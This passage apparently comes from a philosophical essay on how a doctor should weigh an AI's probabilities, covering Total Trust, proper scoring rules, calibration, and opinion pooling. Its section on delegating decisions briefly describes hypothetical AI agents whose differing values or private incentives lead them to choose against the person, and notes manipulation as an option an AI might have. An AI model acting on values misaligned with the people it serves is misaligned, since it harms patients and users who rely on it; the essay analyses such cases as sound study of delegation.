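Total Trust states directly how the doctor's opinions must relate to the expert's for this preference to make sense. It concerns estimates of quantities, such as the number of days a patient will spend in hospital. An estimate is the average of a quantity's possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Credences are included, as estimates of a truth value. Total Trust requires that, for every quantity X and every number t,

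one's estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, is at least t.

Applying this to the negative of X gives the matching rule for "at most". In the example, learning that the expert's credence is at least 0.70 raises the doctor's credence to 1, which Total Trust allows because 1 is at least 0.70. Modesty causes no contradiction here. The expert may not have known that the expert's own credence was so high, but learning this should only strengthen the expert's opinion, so the doctor can still expect to end up on the same side of the threshold.

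Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust is equivalent to preferring that the expert make any decision for you, as long as the number of possibilities is finite. The proof is short when there are only two options. Let X be how much better it would be to treat a patient than not to treat them. An AI that shares the doctor's values treats whenever its estimate of X is at least 0. If the doctor totally trusts it, their own estimate of X in those cases is also at least 0, so they expect treatment to be at least as good as no treatment. In the remaining cases they expect it to be no better. Letting the AI decide is therefore at least as good as always treating and at least as good as never treating. Those are the only alternatives for a doctor who has to settle on a policy before hearing the AI's opinion. (With more than two options the result still holds, but the proof is harder.)

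To see why the preference requires Total Trust, suppose that the AI's estimate of X will be either 10 or 5, and that the doctor's estimate of X, given that the AI's is 10, is only 8. Now let the AI choose between X and a guaranteed 9. It takes X if its estimate is 10 and the 9 if its estimate is 5. In the first case the doctor expects to get 8 instead of 9, so the doctor would do better to take the guaranteed 9 every time. One can construct a similar choice for any other failure of Total Trust.

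Trusting the expert's credences in propositions isn't enough. Kevin Dorst had conjectured that a version of the principle limited to the probabilities of propositions, including conditional probabilities, would be enough, but he and his colleagues found a counterexample by computer. In a medical version of the counterexample, a treatment helps patients with disease 1 and harms the others.

| True disease | Doctor's credence | AI's credences in diseases 1, 2 and 3 | Value of treatment | AI's estimate of that value |
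|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 29 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 | −3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | −13 | 0.6 |

The doctor passes every test about propositions. If they learn that the AI's credence in some disease is at least t, theirs is at least t as well. Yet the AI recommends the treatment whichever disease the patient has, and the doctor's estimate of its value is

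0.17 × 29 − 0.56 × 3 − 0.27 × 13 = −0.26.

Total Trust fails here because the doctor is certain that the AI's estimate is at least 0.3, yet the doctor's own estimate is negative. An AI can therefore look trustworthy on each diagnosis separately and still give bad advice on a decision that depends on several of them.

Dorst and colleagues also work out which experts someone can totally trust. Each candidate's credences must be a weighted average of the credences it would have if it learned that it was the expert and the actual credences of the other candidates it considers possible. System A passes because its 0.70 is between 1 and B's 0.40, and B passes because its 0.40 is between 0 and A's 0.70. In the anti-expert case, A fails because its 0.20 isn't between 1 and B's 0.80. The person deferring must also have credences that are a weighted average of the candidates' credences. A doctor who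 was already 90% confident that A was better couldn't totally trust the expert, because 0.90 is outside the range from 0.40 to 0.70. The doctor would want the bet at a price of 0.80, but the expert's credence would be too low to justify it.

The result also weakens van Fraassen's betting argument for Reflection. Dorst and colleagues show that if you totally trust your future credences, nobody can construct a Dutch book against you from a fixed set of bets offered now and another offered later. So you need only Total Trust to avoid such losses, and Total Trust is weaker than Reflection when the future credences may be modest.

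### Accuracy and good decisions

Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on *every* reasonable measure. A measure is reasonable if it is strictly proper, meaning that people expect to do best with their own estimate. The Brier score is one of infinitely many such measures.

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, uses a theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish to explain why a condition about accuracy should match one about decisions. Suppose someone with a credence of 0.30 in rain will be offered a bet that pays 1 if it rains. The price will be between 0 and 1, with every price equally likely, and they will accept at any price below 0.30. If it rains, they miss a profit at every price above 0.30, and their average loss across all prices is (1 − 0.30)² / 2 = 0.245. If it stays dry, they lose their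 stake at every price below 0.30, and their average loss is 0.30² / 2 = 0.045. These losses are exactly half the Brier scores for the same credence, which are 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry.

The Brier score thus measures how much a credence costs someone who is equally likely to face a bet at any price. Other assumptions about the prices produce other proper scores. A doctor whose decisions mostly depend on whether a probability is above or below 0.05 should use a score that is sensitive to mistakes around 0.05. Levinstein concludes that the right score depends on the decisions a person expects to face. Someone who expects an AI to be more accurate on every proper score therefore expects its probabilities to lead to better results in every mix of decisions.

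*A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (Molinari 2023) uses this connection to give a shorter proof. The proof uses a measure of inaccuracy from the philosopher Jason Konek, which adds up the losses from accepting gambles that turn out to lose and refusing gambles that turn out to pay. You and the expert have the same losses on every gamble where you make the same choice, so only the gambles where you differ affect the comparison. If you totally trust the expert, you expect their choice to be at least as good as yours on each of those. If you don't, there is some gamble on which you expect the expert to do worse than you, and the same is true of all sufficiently similar gambles. You then expect the expert to be less accurate than you on a measure that gives most of its weight to those gambles.

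Some philosophers think the Brier score is the only correct measure of accuracy. On their view, trusting an expert is not equivalent to expecting them to be more accurate than you, because you can expect an expert to have a better Brier score than you without trusting them. Dorst and colleagues take that as a reason to accept many measures. Levinstein's account also suggests a practical reason, since the Brier score averages over many decisions and a good average can include bad results on some of them.

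### Trust on a single question

Most people would be satisfied if they could trust an AI on one question, such as whether a patient has a certain disease, and few want it to make all their decisions. We can limit Total Trust to such a question by applying it only to quantities that depend on the answer, though we then have to add the rule for "at most" separately. *Local Trust*, an essay based on the paper by Dorst and colleagues, gives the example of a weather forecaster called Alice, whose record over 60 days might look like this.

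| Alice's probability of rain | Days | Days with rain | Frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 24 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 60 | 24 | 0.40 |

A listener who knows these frequencies has a credence of 0.40 in rain before hearing the forecast. If they learn only that Alice's probability is at least 0.75, their credence should be 18/24, or 0.75. If they learn only that it is at most 0.75, their credence should be 20/56, or about 0.36. The corresponding conditions hold at the other thresholds too, so the listener totally trusts Alice about rain. But if they learn that her probability is *exactly* 0.75, their credence should be 0.70, so they trust Alice without satisfying the expert principle. Modesty doesn't explain this, since Alice may be certain of her own credences.

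Suppose that each day the listener can pay 0.72 for a bet that pays 1 if it rains. They can decide using their original credence of 0.40, let Alice decide, or hear the forecast and decide using their updated credence.

| Credence used | Days on which the bet is accepted | Total gain over 60 days | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The listener's original 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 |
| Alice's | 24 | 0.72 | 0.1458 |
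| The listener's, updated on Alice's | 4 | 1.12 | 0.1450 |

Alice loses 0.40 over the 20 days when the forecast is 0.75, but wins more than that on the four days when she is certain. A listener who hears the forecast can keep those four bets and refuse the others. *Local Trust* concludes that, in general, the updated credence is better than the expert's, which is better than the original one. So even someone who regards an expert as superior at every price may still be able to improve on the expert's probabilities.

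The listener is now more of an expert than Alice on her reliability, though not on the weather, so the listener's trust in her has to stay local. Suppose a bookmaker offers a bet on rain at 0.72 and cancels it unless Alice's probability is 0.75. On a day when it is 0.75, Alice expects to gain 0.03, while the listener expects to lose 0.02. The listener therefore doesn't trust Alice with bets that depend on the forecast as well as the weather. When an expert is certain of their own credences, any gap between a report and what you would believe after hearing it makes such a bet possible, so totally trusting such an expert on *every* question amounts to satisfying Reflection.

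Not every useful forecaster passes even the local test. Suppose another forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.8 on half of all days and 0.2 on the other half, and it rains on 70% of the first group and 30% of the second. A listener who learns that the forecast is at least 0.8 should be at only 0.7, so Total Trust fails. For a bet that costs 0.75 and pays 1, the forecaster would accept on half of the days and lose 0.05 on average each time:

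0.5 × (0.70 − 0.75) = −0.025 a day.

With their original credence of 0.50, the listener would have refused the bet and lost nothing. But the forecaster's Brier score is 0.22, which is better than the listener's 0.25. A listener who treats every 0.8 as 0.7 and every 0.2 as 0.3 scores 0.21 and makes no bad bets.

Alice's 0.75 is too high by 0.05 and this forecaster's 0.8 is too high by 0.10, but Alice's four certain and correct days matter more than the size of her error. Without them, betting at 0.72 by her forecasts would lose money, and the listener could no longer totally trust her. So if you have to choose a policy in advance, whether it is safe to act on a forecast of 0.75 without correcting it can depend on how the forecaster does on other days. Once you have heard the forecast, only days like this one matter. Researchers have measured overconfidence in many AIs. Such an AI may therefore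 deserve a large influence on the doctor's credence, even if the doctor shouldn't let its raw probabilities decide who gets treated.

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) studies a similar problem using frequencies instead of credences. It defines regret as how much worse people would do by acting on a forecaster's probabilities than by acting every day on the overall frequency of rain. If forecasts are calibrated, average regret is close to zero in the long run, whatever a person's stakes. Miscalibrated forecasts can also keep everyone's regret low, as Alice's do. But a forecaster who aims only for a good Brier score may leave some people with substantial regret. U-calibration is the largest regret on any proper score within fixed bounds. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) uses a simpler measure that is equivalent to U-calibration up to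 a constant factor.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no questions, checking one family of simple scores, each corresponding to a single betting price, is nearly enough, because the largest regret among these scores is at least half of the largest overall. This suggests a test that a hospital could run on its own records. For each probability at which a doctor might start treatment, the hospital could compare the results of following the AI's probabilities with those of treating everyone and of treating no one. If following the AI does worse than one of these alternatives at a threshold of 0.75 but not at 0.25, doctors who start treatment at 0.25 can use its probabilities directly, while those who start at 0.75 should correct them first.

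With three or more possible outcomes, the test has to cover decisions that depend on all of them. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that forecasts can be well calibrated for each outcome separately and still cause large regret, the same problem as in the three-disease case. For such questions, Dorst and colleagues prove that preferring the expert's decisions requires local trust, but they only conjecture that local trust is enough.

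The test also compares the AI with a person who knows only the overall frequency, and a doctor usually knows more. In the earlier example, the AI gave 100 patients a probability of 0.30, when a simple test could divide them into groups with frequencies of 0.50 and 0.10. Before running that test, the doctor could totally trust the AI about the disease. After a positive result they can't, because the AI's credence is at most 0.30 and theirs is 0.50. Total Trust, like the expert principle, depends on what a person knows.

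### Letting the AI decide

So far the AI has supplied probabilities and the doctor has decided what to do with them, based on the doctor's own values. An AI that makes the decision itself may have different aims. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to this case. Its model includes how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and its reach, meaning the range of decisions and options available to it. The person may be uncertain about all three.

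The model assumes that both parties are Bayesians who maximize expected utility. Herrmann and colleagues admit that this rarely holds in practice, especially for neural networks, whose preferences may be inconsistent or change with the context. They defend the assumption as a benchmark and argue that if handing over decisions is difficult even with a transparent and rational AI, it will be harder with an opaque one. This argument is plausible for their negative results but gives less support to the positive ones, because an AI that is worth trusting in the model might behave differently when someone rewords the question.

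Their main theorem gives the condition under which a person should be willing to delegate every decision to the AI. Whatever beliefs and values the AI might have, if the person would expect one act to be better than another by their own values after learning them, the AI must rank those acts in the same order. It follows that if the AI considers one event more probable than another, the person must not hold the opposite opinion after learning the AI's beliefs and values. The theorem assumes that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the available acts include every combination of the form "do this if a certain event occurs, and that otherwise".

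The proof uses the same device as the cancelled bet on rain. Suppose that, if the AI turned out to have certain beliefs and values, the person would prefer surgery but the AI would choose a drug. We can then construct a decision in which the two options have different results only if the AI has those beliefs and values. Delegating this decision can only make things worse for the person, so they shouldn't be willing to delegate every decision.

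Herrmann and colleagues conclude that universal delegation requires near-perfect alignment of values. The requirement is this strict largely because it covers every decision. An AI might share the doctor's values except that it subtracts 1 unit for each day in a hospital bed, which the doctor ignores. If one treatment brings a benefit of 10.5 units but needs an extra day in bed, and another brings 10 units and doesn't, the AI chooses the second and the patient loses half a unit. That single loss violates the condition, even if the AI makes much better choices than the doctor whenever more is at stake. The theorem shows that such an AI will sometimes choose wrongly by the doctor's standards, but not how much patients will lose as a result. The total loss could still be large if the AI made the same small mistake for a million patients.

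Delegating a limited class of decisions is much easier to justify, because the specially constructed decisions may never come up. Herrmann and colleagues describe a person with a credence of 0.50 in rain and an AI with the same values whose credence will be either 0.60 or 0.40. The person thinks the AI is extremely underconfident, so they would be certain of rain if they learned that its credence was 0.60, and certain of dry weather if they learned that it was 0.40. The only decision will be whether to accept a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price nobody knows yet.

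| Price | Average gain if the person decides alone | Average gain if the AI decides | Average gain if the person decides after learning the AI's credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The person should let the AI decide, whatever the price. At 0.90, though, they would disagree with the AI if they learned that its credence was 0.60, because they would want the bet and the AI would refuse it. Delegation is still reasonable because the person would also have refused if they had decided alone. The last column shows that learning the AI's credence and then deciding is better still. A doctor who can read the AI's probability and has time to think about it therefore needs some further reason to hand over the decision. The doctor might have too many cases to review, or the AI might be able to do things the doctor can't.

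An agent's better information can fail to benefit a person if the agent has different values. In another of their examples, a person can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each with the same probability, or leave it closed and get 0. Opening it brings 2 on average. An agent that chooses for the person first learns one of the two amounts that *aren't* in the box. With the person's values, the agent would raise the average to 2.33 by leaving the box closed after learning that it doesn't contain the 8. But suppose the agent also has an equal chance of getting a private bonus of 4 or a private penalty of 3 for opening the box. It will then sometimes open the box when leaving it closed would be better for the person, or the reverse. The person's average drops to about 1.92, slightly less than the 2 they would get without help.

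Having access to more options can shift the balance in the opposite direction. Suppose a person and an agent have the same beliefs and values, but the person can access only three boxes, while the agent can access those three and two others.

| Possible contents, equally likely | Average if opened | Best choice | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Open | Both |
| −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Either | Both |
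| −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Leave closed | Both |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Open | Agent only |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Open | Agent only |

If each party gets one of their boxes at random, the person can expect about 0.67 and the agent 1.9. The agent could keep a fee of 1 and still leave the person better off, at 0.9. Herrmann and colleagues point out that even an agent that tried to minimize the person's payoff would be worth using if its worst option was better than the person's best.

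An AI's reach can also be a reason not to delegate. The AI might have options that people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation, and might face situations that they never would, such as automated negotiations with very high stakes. Even a person who totally trusted its beliefs and shared its values could be better off keeping the decision if delegating would lead to worse problems than they would otherwise have had.

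All of this requires estimates of the AI's accuracy, values and reach. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people could sometimes learn by trial and error whether to delegate. In their simulations, a standard learning algorithm that repeatedly chose whether to delegate tended to settle on the better policy, provided the payoffs didn't vary too much. A hospital could use this approach for routine appointment reminders, but not for a decision that arises only once or one in which a single mistake would be disastrous.

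## Averaging one's own probability with the AI's

A doctor who keeps the decision still needs a probability to base it on, and the simplest way to give the AI some influence over that probability is to take an average. If the doctor gives the AI a weight of w, then

new credence = w × the AI's credence + (1 − w) × the doctor's own credence.

If the doctor's probability is 0.40, the AI's is 0.20 and the AI's gets a weight of 1/4, the result is 0.35. A weight of 0 means ignoring the AI and a weight of 1 means deferring to it completely. The formula seems to give an exact answer for everything in between, which partial deference was missing. Statisticians call it linear pooling. It works for any number of people, as long as no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1.

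*Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew 2025) traces the formula back at least to a 1961 paper by the statistician Mervyn Stone. In the 1970s Morris DeGroot described a group whose members keep averaging one another's opinions until they agree, and the philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner later argued that rational people who respect each other's judgment should reach a consensus this way. Suppose the doctor gives the AI a weight of 1/2, and the AI, if it could take part, would give the doctor 1/4. Their probabilities are 0.30 and 0.25 after one round, 0.275 and 0.2625 after two, and eventually converge on about 0.267. Neither learns anything new about the patient after the first round, so the procedure is easier to defend as a way for a group to settle on one figure than as a way for a doctor to find the right one.

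### How accurate an average is

If a proposition is true, credences of 0.6 and 0.9 in it have Brier scores of 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The mean of the two credences, 0.75, scores 0.0625. If the proposition is false, the two scores average 0.585 and the mean scores 0.5625. The gain is 0.0225 either way, which is the square of 0.15, the distance of each credence from the mean. In general,

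score of the mean = mean of the scores − mean squared distance from the mean.

So the mean never scores worse than the individuals do on average, and it scores better whenever they disagree.

The same holds for estimates of any quantity. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine three people guessing the weight of a 91-kilogram marrow at 100, 94 and 93 kilograms. Their squared errors average 31.3, but the squared error of their mean guess is 21.8. Elkin and Pettigrew also prove that equal-weight averaging is the only rule that guarantees such an improvement whatever the guesses and the true values are.

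This guarantee compares the average with an individual picked at random. In the example with 0.6 and 0.9, the mean still scores much worse than the person who said 0.9. A doctor who knows that the AI is the better judge wouldn't pick at random, so the relevant comparison is with the AI alone. In the X-ray example, the AI is right 90% of the time and the doctor 70%, with independent errors. Suppose the AI reports 0.9 or 0.1 for a fracture, and the doctor's credence is 0.7 or 0.3.

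| Credence used | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| The doctor's | 0.210 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.113 |
| The AI's | 0.090 |
| Average with a weight of 0.90 on the AI (the best fixed weight) | 0.089 |
| Conditionalizing on both opinions | 0.084 |

The equal-weight average scores much better than 0.150, the mean of the two individual scores, but worse than the doctor would by copying the AI. Even the best possible weight achieves only a small part of the improvement that the doctor's reading could provide.

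Elkin and Pettigrew report another argument from accuracy. If a group adopts a credence that isn't a weighted average of its members' credences, there is some other credence that every member expects to be more accurate. If the doctor's probability is 0.40 and the AI's is 0.20, for example, 0.40 has a higher expected accuracy than 0.50 on both probabilities. This is a good reason for a committee to report a weighted average, since otherwise all its members could object. But Elkin and Pettigrew point out that an individual updating their own credence doesn't need anyone else's approval. In the case of the unrecorded family history, 0.50 was the right credence once the doctor's and the AI's information was combined, although it would have looked like a mistake judged by either of their earlier probabilities.

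### What the weights could mean

To use the formula, the doctor has to choose a weight, and "the AI deserves more weight" doesn't specify one. In some cases the weight has an obvious meaning. If the doctor estimates the rate of a disease at 0.40 from 40 patients, and the AI estimates it at 0.20 from 360 different patients, then 16 + 72 = 88 of the 400 patients had it. The combined estimate is 0.22, which is the average of the two estimates with a weight of 0.9 on the AI's, because the AI has 90% of the data. This works because both are estimating a frequency by counting. It doesn't apply to two pieces of evidence about whether one particular patient is ill.

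Another interpretation comes from the debate about epistemic authority. On a proposal called weighted deference, the weight is the probability that the other party is the better judge. A doctor at 0.40 who is 90% sure that the AI is better, and hears 0.20, should move to

0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.22.

Only someone certain that the AI is the better judge would defer to it completely. The proposal assumes that the better judge has all the evidence the worse one has.

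Conditionalization gives this result under certain conditions. Let S be the proposition that the AI is the better judge, and x the credence it reports. By the laws of probability, the doctor's credence in the disease after hearing x should be

C(S | x) × C(p | S and x) + C(not S | x) × C(p | not S and x).

To turn this into weighted deference, we have to assume that the doctor would adopt x if sure of S, and would stay at 0.40 if sure S was false. The second assumption is doubtful, because a worse judge can still be informative, as the doctor was about the X-rays. Also, the weight in the formula is the doctor's credence in S *after* hearing the report, which normally depends on what the report was.

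Suppose the doctor starts with a probability of 0.40 and is 80% confident that the AI is the better judge. The table shows how often the doctor expects the AI to give each of three reports.

| AI's report | How often, if it is the better judge | How often, if it isn't | Weight after the report | Doctor's new credence | Result with a fixed weight of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 60% | 20% | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
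| 0.65 | 30% | 30% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.85 | 10% | 50% | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

A report of 0.85 moves the doctor no further than a report of 0.65, because the higher report also makes them trust the AI less. A doctor who used a fixed weight of 0.80 would expect to end up at 0.44 on average, which is inconsistent with their current credence of 0.40.

An expert's report can also get more weight when it is extreme. In *Mixing Expert Opinion*, Weatherson (2021) imagines an urn with equal numbers of white and black marbles, one of which has an invisible mark. Two experts each give a credence that the marked marble is white. The first sees a jar containing it and 19 others. Ten unmarked marbles are then removed before the second expert sees the jar, so the second expert knows more. A listener hears both credences, with the first expert's rounded to the nearest tenth, but isn't told which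 expert saw 20 marbles and which saw ten.

If the reports are 0.6 and 0.9, the listener should adopt 0.9, not the average of 0.75. An expert who saw 20 marbles and reported 0.9 would have seen at most three black ones, so the smaller jar couldn't have held four. The expert who said 0.9 must therefore be better informed. If the reports are 0.5 and 0.6, the listener can't be sure who knows more and should adopt about 0.56.

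Weights also have to change when other evidence arrives. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two equally good judges of a horse race. One thought it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday, and the other thought it very unlikely. Then they read in the newspaper that Sugar won. If their credences in Sugar's win were 0.8 and 0.2 and their weights were equal before, a theorem by Howard Raiffa implies that their weights should now be 0.8 and 0.2. This makes sense if a weight is a credence about whom to believe, since the judge who gave the win a higher probability has earned more trust.

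The same interpretation explains why averaging can make two unrelated events appear related, which looks like a defect. In another of Elkin and Pettigrew's examples, Bill gives heads a probability of 0.25 and rain 0.70, while Sue gives them 0.60 and 0.40. Both think the coin and the weather are unrelated. Their average probability is 0.425 for heads and 0.55 for rain, but only 0.2075 for both together, less than the 0.234 that comes from multiplying the two averages. The lower number is correct for someone who thinks that either Bill or Sue is right about everything, because heads would be evidence that Sue is right, and she thinks rain is less likely than Bill does. But a group that uses the average for some bets and treats the coin and the weather as unrelated for others can accept bets that together are certain to lose money. In the example, a bookmaker can make a guaranteed $52.50 from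 such a group on bets with a $1,000 prize.

### Deferring to two experts at once

The trouble with fixed weights is more general. Gallow, in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, considers someone with two weather forecasters, Al and Bert, who hasn't yet seen either forecast. Let A and B be their probabilities of rain. This person would like their credences to meet four conditions:

1. They think that A and B might differ.
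2. Given only that A is a, their credence in rain is a.
3. Given only that B is b, their credence in rain is b.
4. Given both forecasts, their credence in rain is αa + βb, where α and β are fixed positive weights that add up to 1.

Each condition seems modest, but no one can satisfy all four and obey the laws of probability. To prove it, suppose that Al's forecast is a. The person's credence in rain must be the average of what it would be for each forecast that Bert might give. By condition 4, this average is

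αa + β × (the expected value of B, given that A is a).

Condition 2 requires it to equal a, so the expected value of B given that A is a must also be a. By the same argument with condition 3, the expected value of A given that B is b must be b, so each forecast must be an unbiased estimate of the other.

Now consider the expected value of the product AB. For any given a, the expected value of B is a, so AB has the same expected value as A². Exchanging the forecasters shows that it also has the same expected value as B². Writing E for expected value,

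E[(A − B)²] = E[A²] − 2E[AB] + E[B²] = 0.

A square can't be negative, so its expected value is zero only if the person is certain that A and B are equal, which contradicts condition 1.

For example, a friend might remember that both forecasters used 1/3, but not whether either of them meant the probability of rain or of a dry day. Each forecast for rain is then either 1/3 or 2/3. The conflict arises on days when Al says 1/3 and Bert says 2/3. By condition 2, it should rain on a third of all the days when Al says 1/3. It rains on a third of the days when both say 1/3, so it must also rain on a third of the days when Al says 1/3 and Bert says 2/3. But by condition 3, it should rain on two thirds of all the days when Bert says 2/3. It rains on two thirds of the days when both say 2/3, so it must also rain on two thirds of the days when Al says 1/3 and Bert says 2/3. It can't rain on both a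 third and two thirds of the same days, so the person must be certain that such days never occur.

This argument used condition 4 only for days when the forecasters agree. Letting the weights vary with the forecasts therefore wouldn't help in this example, as Gallow points out.

The doctor can be one of the experts. Suppose that, before examining a patient, the doctor plans to adopt whatever credence the examination leads them to, and would also adopt the AI's credence if they heard that alone. If the two differ, the doctor plans to average them. By the theorem, this plan is incoherent unless the doctor is certain that the two credences will be the same. Likewise, a hospital with two AI systems can't coherently treat each of them as an expert whose figures doctors should adopt, average the figures when they differ, and expect them to differ sometimes.

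*A Trilemma about Deference, Judgment Aggregation and Disagreement*, by the philosopher Snow Zhang, notes that Richard Bradley proved the impossibility independently, and extends it to any finite number of experts and any rule of compromise. A rule counts as a compromise if its output lies between the experts' lowest and highest credences, and equals either one only when all the experts agree. The extension covers averages whose weights depend on the reports, as long as the experts have only finitely many possible reports.

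Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *how to serve two epistemic masters*, prove a similar result for two experts. Take the highest credence that either expert might report, say 0.9, and suppose Al reports it. If Bert might report something lower, any compromise in that case would be below 0.9, and no other case could offset this because neither expert ever reports more than 0.9. The person's credence given Al's 0.9 would then be less than 0.9, so they wouldn't be deferring to Al. To defer to both experts, they must therefore be certain that if either reports 0.9, the other does too. Setting those cases aside, we can repeat the argument for the next highest report, and so on through the rest.

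In an example from Wroński and Gyenis, a parent wants to know whether their child ate a peanut-filled cookie. One teacher, Dan, remembers only the cookie's colour and gives a probability of 0.4 or 0.6. Another, Eve, remembers only its shape and gives 0.3 or 0.7. If the parent always compromises between the two, they can defer to Dan but not to Eve, because Dan never goes as high as 0.7 and so the compromise is always below 0.7 when Eve says 0.7. Wroński and Gyenis find it troubling that whether the parent can trust Eve depends on what Dan might say, and they suspect that conditions like 2 and 3 don't capture trust properly. The example can also count against compromising, because colour and shape are different evidence and the parent has no reason to think the answer should lie between the two probabilities.

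### Which condition to give up

Gallow would give up conditions 2 and 3. When we plan to use two forecasts, it may be reasonable to defer to neither alone. In the example with 1/3 and 2/3, someone could adopt a probability of 1/3 if both forecasters say 1/3, 2/3 if both say 2/3, and 1/2 if the forecasters differ. If this person considers the four combinations equally likely and hears only that Al says 1/3, their probability should be 5/12, halfway between 1/3 and 1/2, because Bert is as likely to say 2/3 as 1/3.

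Averaging suits two judges who have the same evidence and sometimes misread it. A doctor who thinks an AI's figures contain random errors has a reason not to adopt any of them exactly, and a second opinion on the same evidence helps to cancel those errors. *A Trilemma about Deference, Judgment Aggregation and Disagreement* argues that the theorem is a problem for conciliationism, the view that people who disagree with an equally good judge should move towards that judge's opinion. The problem arises only for conciliationists who would also adopt either opinion outright if they heard it alone, which someone who worries about misreadings needn't do.

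Gallow also considers letting one expert trump the other. If the person always follows Al when the two differ, they can still defer to Al. But if they again think the four combinations equally likely, hearing only that Bert says 1/3 would leave them at 1/2, so they would learn nothing from Bert. Trumping is right if the person knows that Al has all of Bert's evidence, but then they are deferring completely to Al rather than compromising.

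If the experts have separate evidence, it is better to give up condition 4. Schwarz's *How to serve two epistemic masters* shows that one can defer to two experts by combining their probabilities differently in different cases. Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.8. Your own credence tomorrow might be 1 because you see rain, 0 because you see it is dry, 0.6 because you haven't looked, or 0.7 because you looked and saw only fog.

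| Your credence tomorrow | How likely, given a chance of 0.8 | What to believe, given both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1 |
| 0 | 5% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 0.75 |

The right-hand column averages 0.8, as deferring to the chance requires. Tomorrow's credence overrides the chance if you have seen the weather, and the chance overrides your credence if you haven't looked. In the case of fog, Schwarz assumes a figure halfway between the two, but the fog could also make the answer higher than 0.8 or lower than 0.7. A doctor whose later credence might come from a conclusive biopsy, or from no new test, should be just as flexible about combining it with the AI's.

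The parent can also defer to both teachers by using a rule that isn't a compromise. Multiplicative pooling multiplies the two credences in the proposition, multiplies the two credences in its negation, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

new credence = xy / (xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)).

| Dan | Eve | How often | Multiplicative pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 27% | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 23% | 0.61 |
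| 0.6 | 0.3 | 23% | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 27% | 0.78 |

Given only that Eve says 0.7, the parent's credence is (0.23 × 0.61 + 0.27 × 0.78) / 0.50, which is 0.70 apart from rounding error. The same holds for the other three reports. The parent goes above 0.7 when Dan also leans towards peanuts and below it when he doesn't.

Wroński and Gyenis point out that multiplicative pooling doesn't always allow such trust. Suppose one expert only ever reports 0.7 or 0.8, and the other only 0.6 or 0.9. When the first expert reports 0.8, multiplying gives a result above 0.8 whichever number the second reports. But this formula assumes that everyone started at 0.5, and a person who defers to an expert who never goes below 0.7 can't have started there. Once we correct for the starting point, as explained below, the person can defer to both experts.

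Anyone who still wants to average can settle for deferring to the experts almost exactly. In an example from Wroński and Gyenis, two experts disagree only 4% of the time, and then by only 0.1. Someone who averages their figures can defer to one exactly and to the other within 0.002. In another example the experts never agree. One says 0.2 or 0.8 and the other says 0.4 or 0.6, and someone who averages them has to treat a report of 0.2 from the first as about 0.33. The theorem therefore makes little practical difference for two AIs that nearly always give almost the same figure. It matters for AIs that often disagree, and a hospital most needs a rule for those.

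One exception requires infinitely many possible reports. *Deference and Infinite Frames* (Weatherson 2026, *Australasian Journal of Logic*) describes two forecasters who could each report any probability between 0 and 1. A coin toss decided which of them knows everything the other knows and more. A listener can defer to each forecaster alone and still hold a probability strictly between their reports whenever they differ. The argument from the highest report doesn't apply, because for any report below 1 there is a higher one.

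The listener's weights are credences about who is better informed, so they vary with the reports. If Al says 0.75 and Bert says 0.6, Bert gets a weight of about 0.36 and the listener ends at 0.70. If Bert says 0.9 instead, his weight rises to about 0.86 and the listener ends at 0.88. Gallow's theorem doesn't assume finitely many reports, so it rules out fixed weights even when there are infinitely many. Weatherson thinks that infinite models can be good idealizations of finite people, just as we say someone is thinking about a circle and not a polygon with very many sides. An AI that reports whole percentages can give only 101 answers, so the finite result applies to it, but the exceptions that result forces might all involve extreme reports that the AI hardly ever gives.

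### Different rules for one case

Suppose a doctor and an AI both start at even odds on a diagnosis. The doctor's evidence takes them to 0.70 and the AI's takes it to 0.80. In odds, these are 7/3 and 4. Linear pooling with equal weights gives 0.75. Geometric pooling takes the square root of the product of the odds:

odds = √(7/3 × 4) ≈ 3.06, and probability ≈ 0.753.

Multiplicative pooling leaves out the square root:

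odds = 7/3 × 4 ≈ 9.33, and probability ≈ 0.903.

Philosophers also call the multiplicative rule upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". The two kinds of average give nearly the same answer here, while multiplying gives a very different one. Which answer is correct depends on facts beyond the two probabilities.

| How the evidence is related | Correct credence |
|---|---|
| The AI has all of the doctor's evidence and more | 0.80 |
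| The doctor has all of the AI's evidence and more | 0.70 |
| They have completely separate evidence | 0.90 |
| They share one finding with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the rest is separate | 0.86 |
| They have the same evidence, and each is equally likely to be the one who read it correctly | 0.75 |

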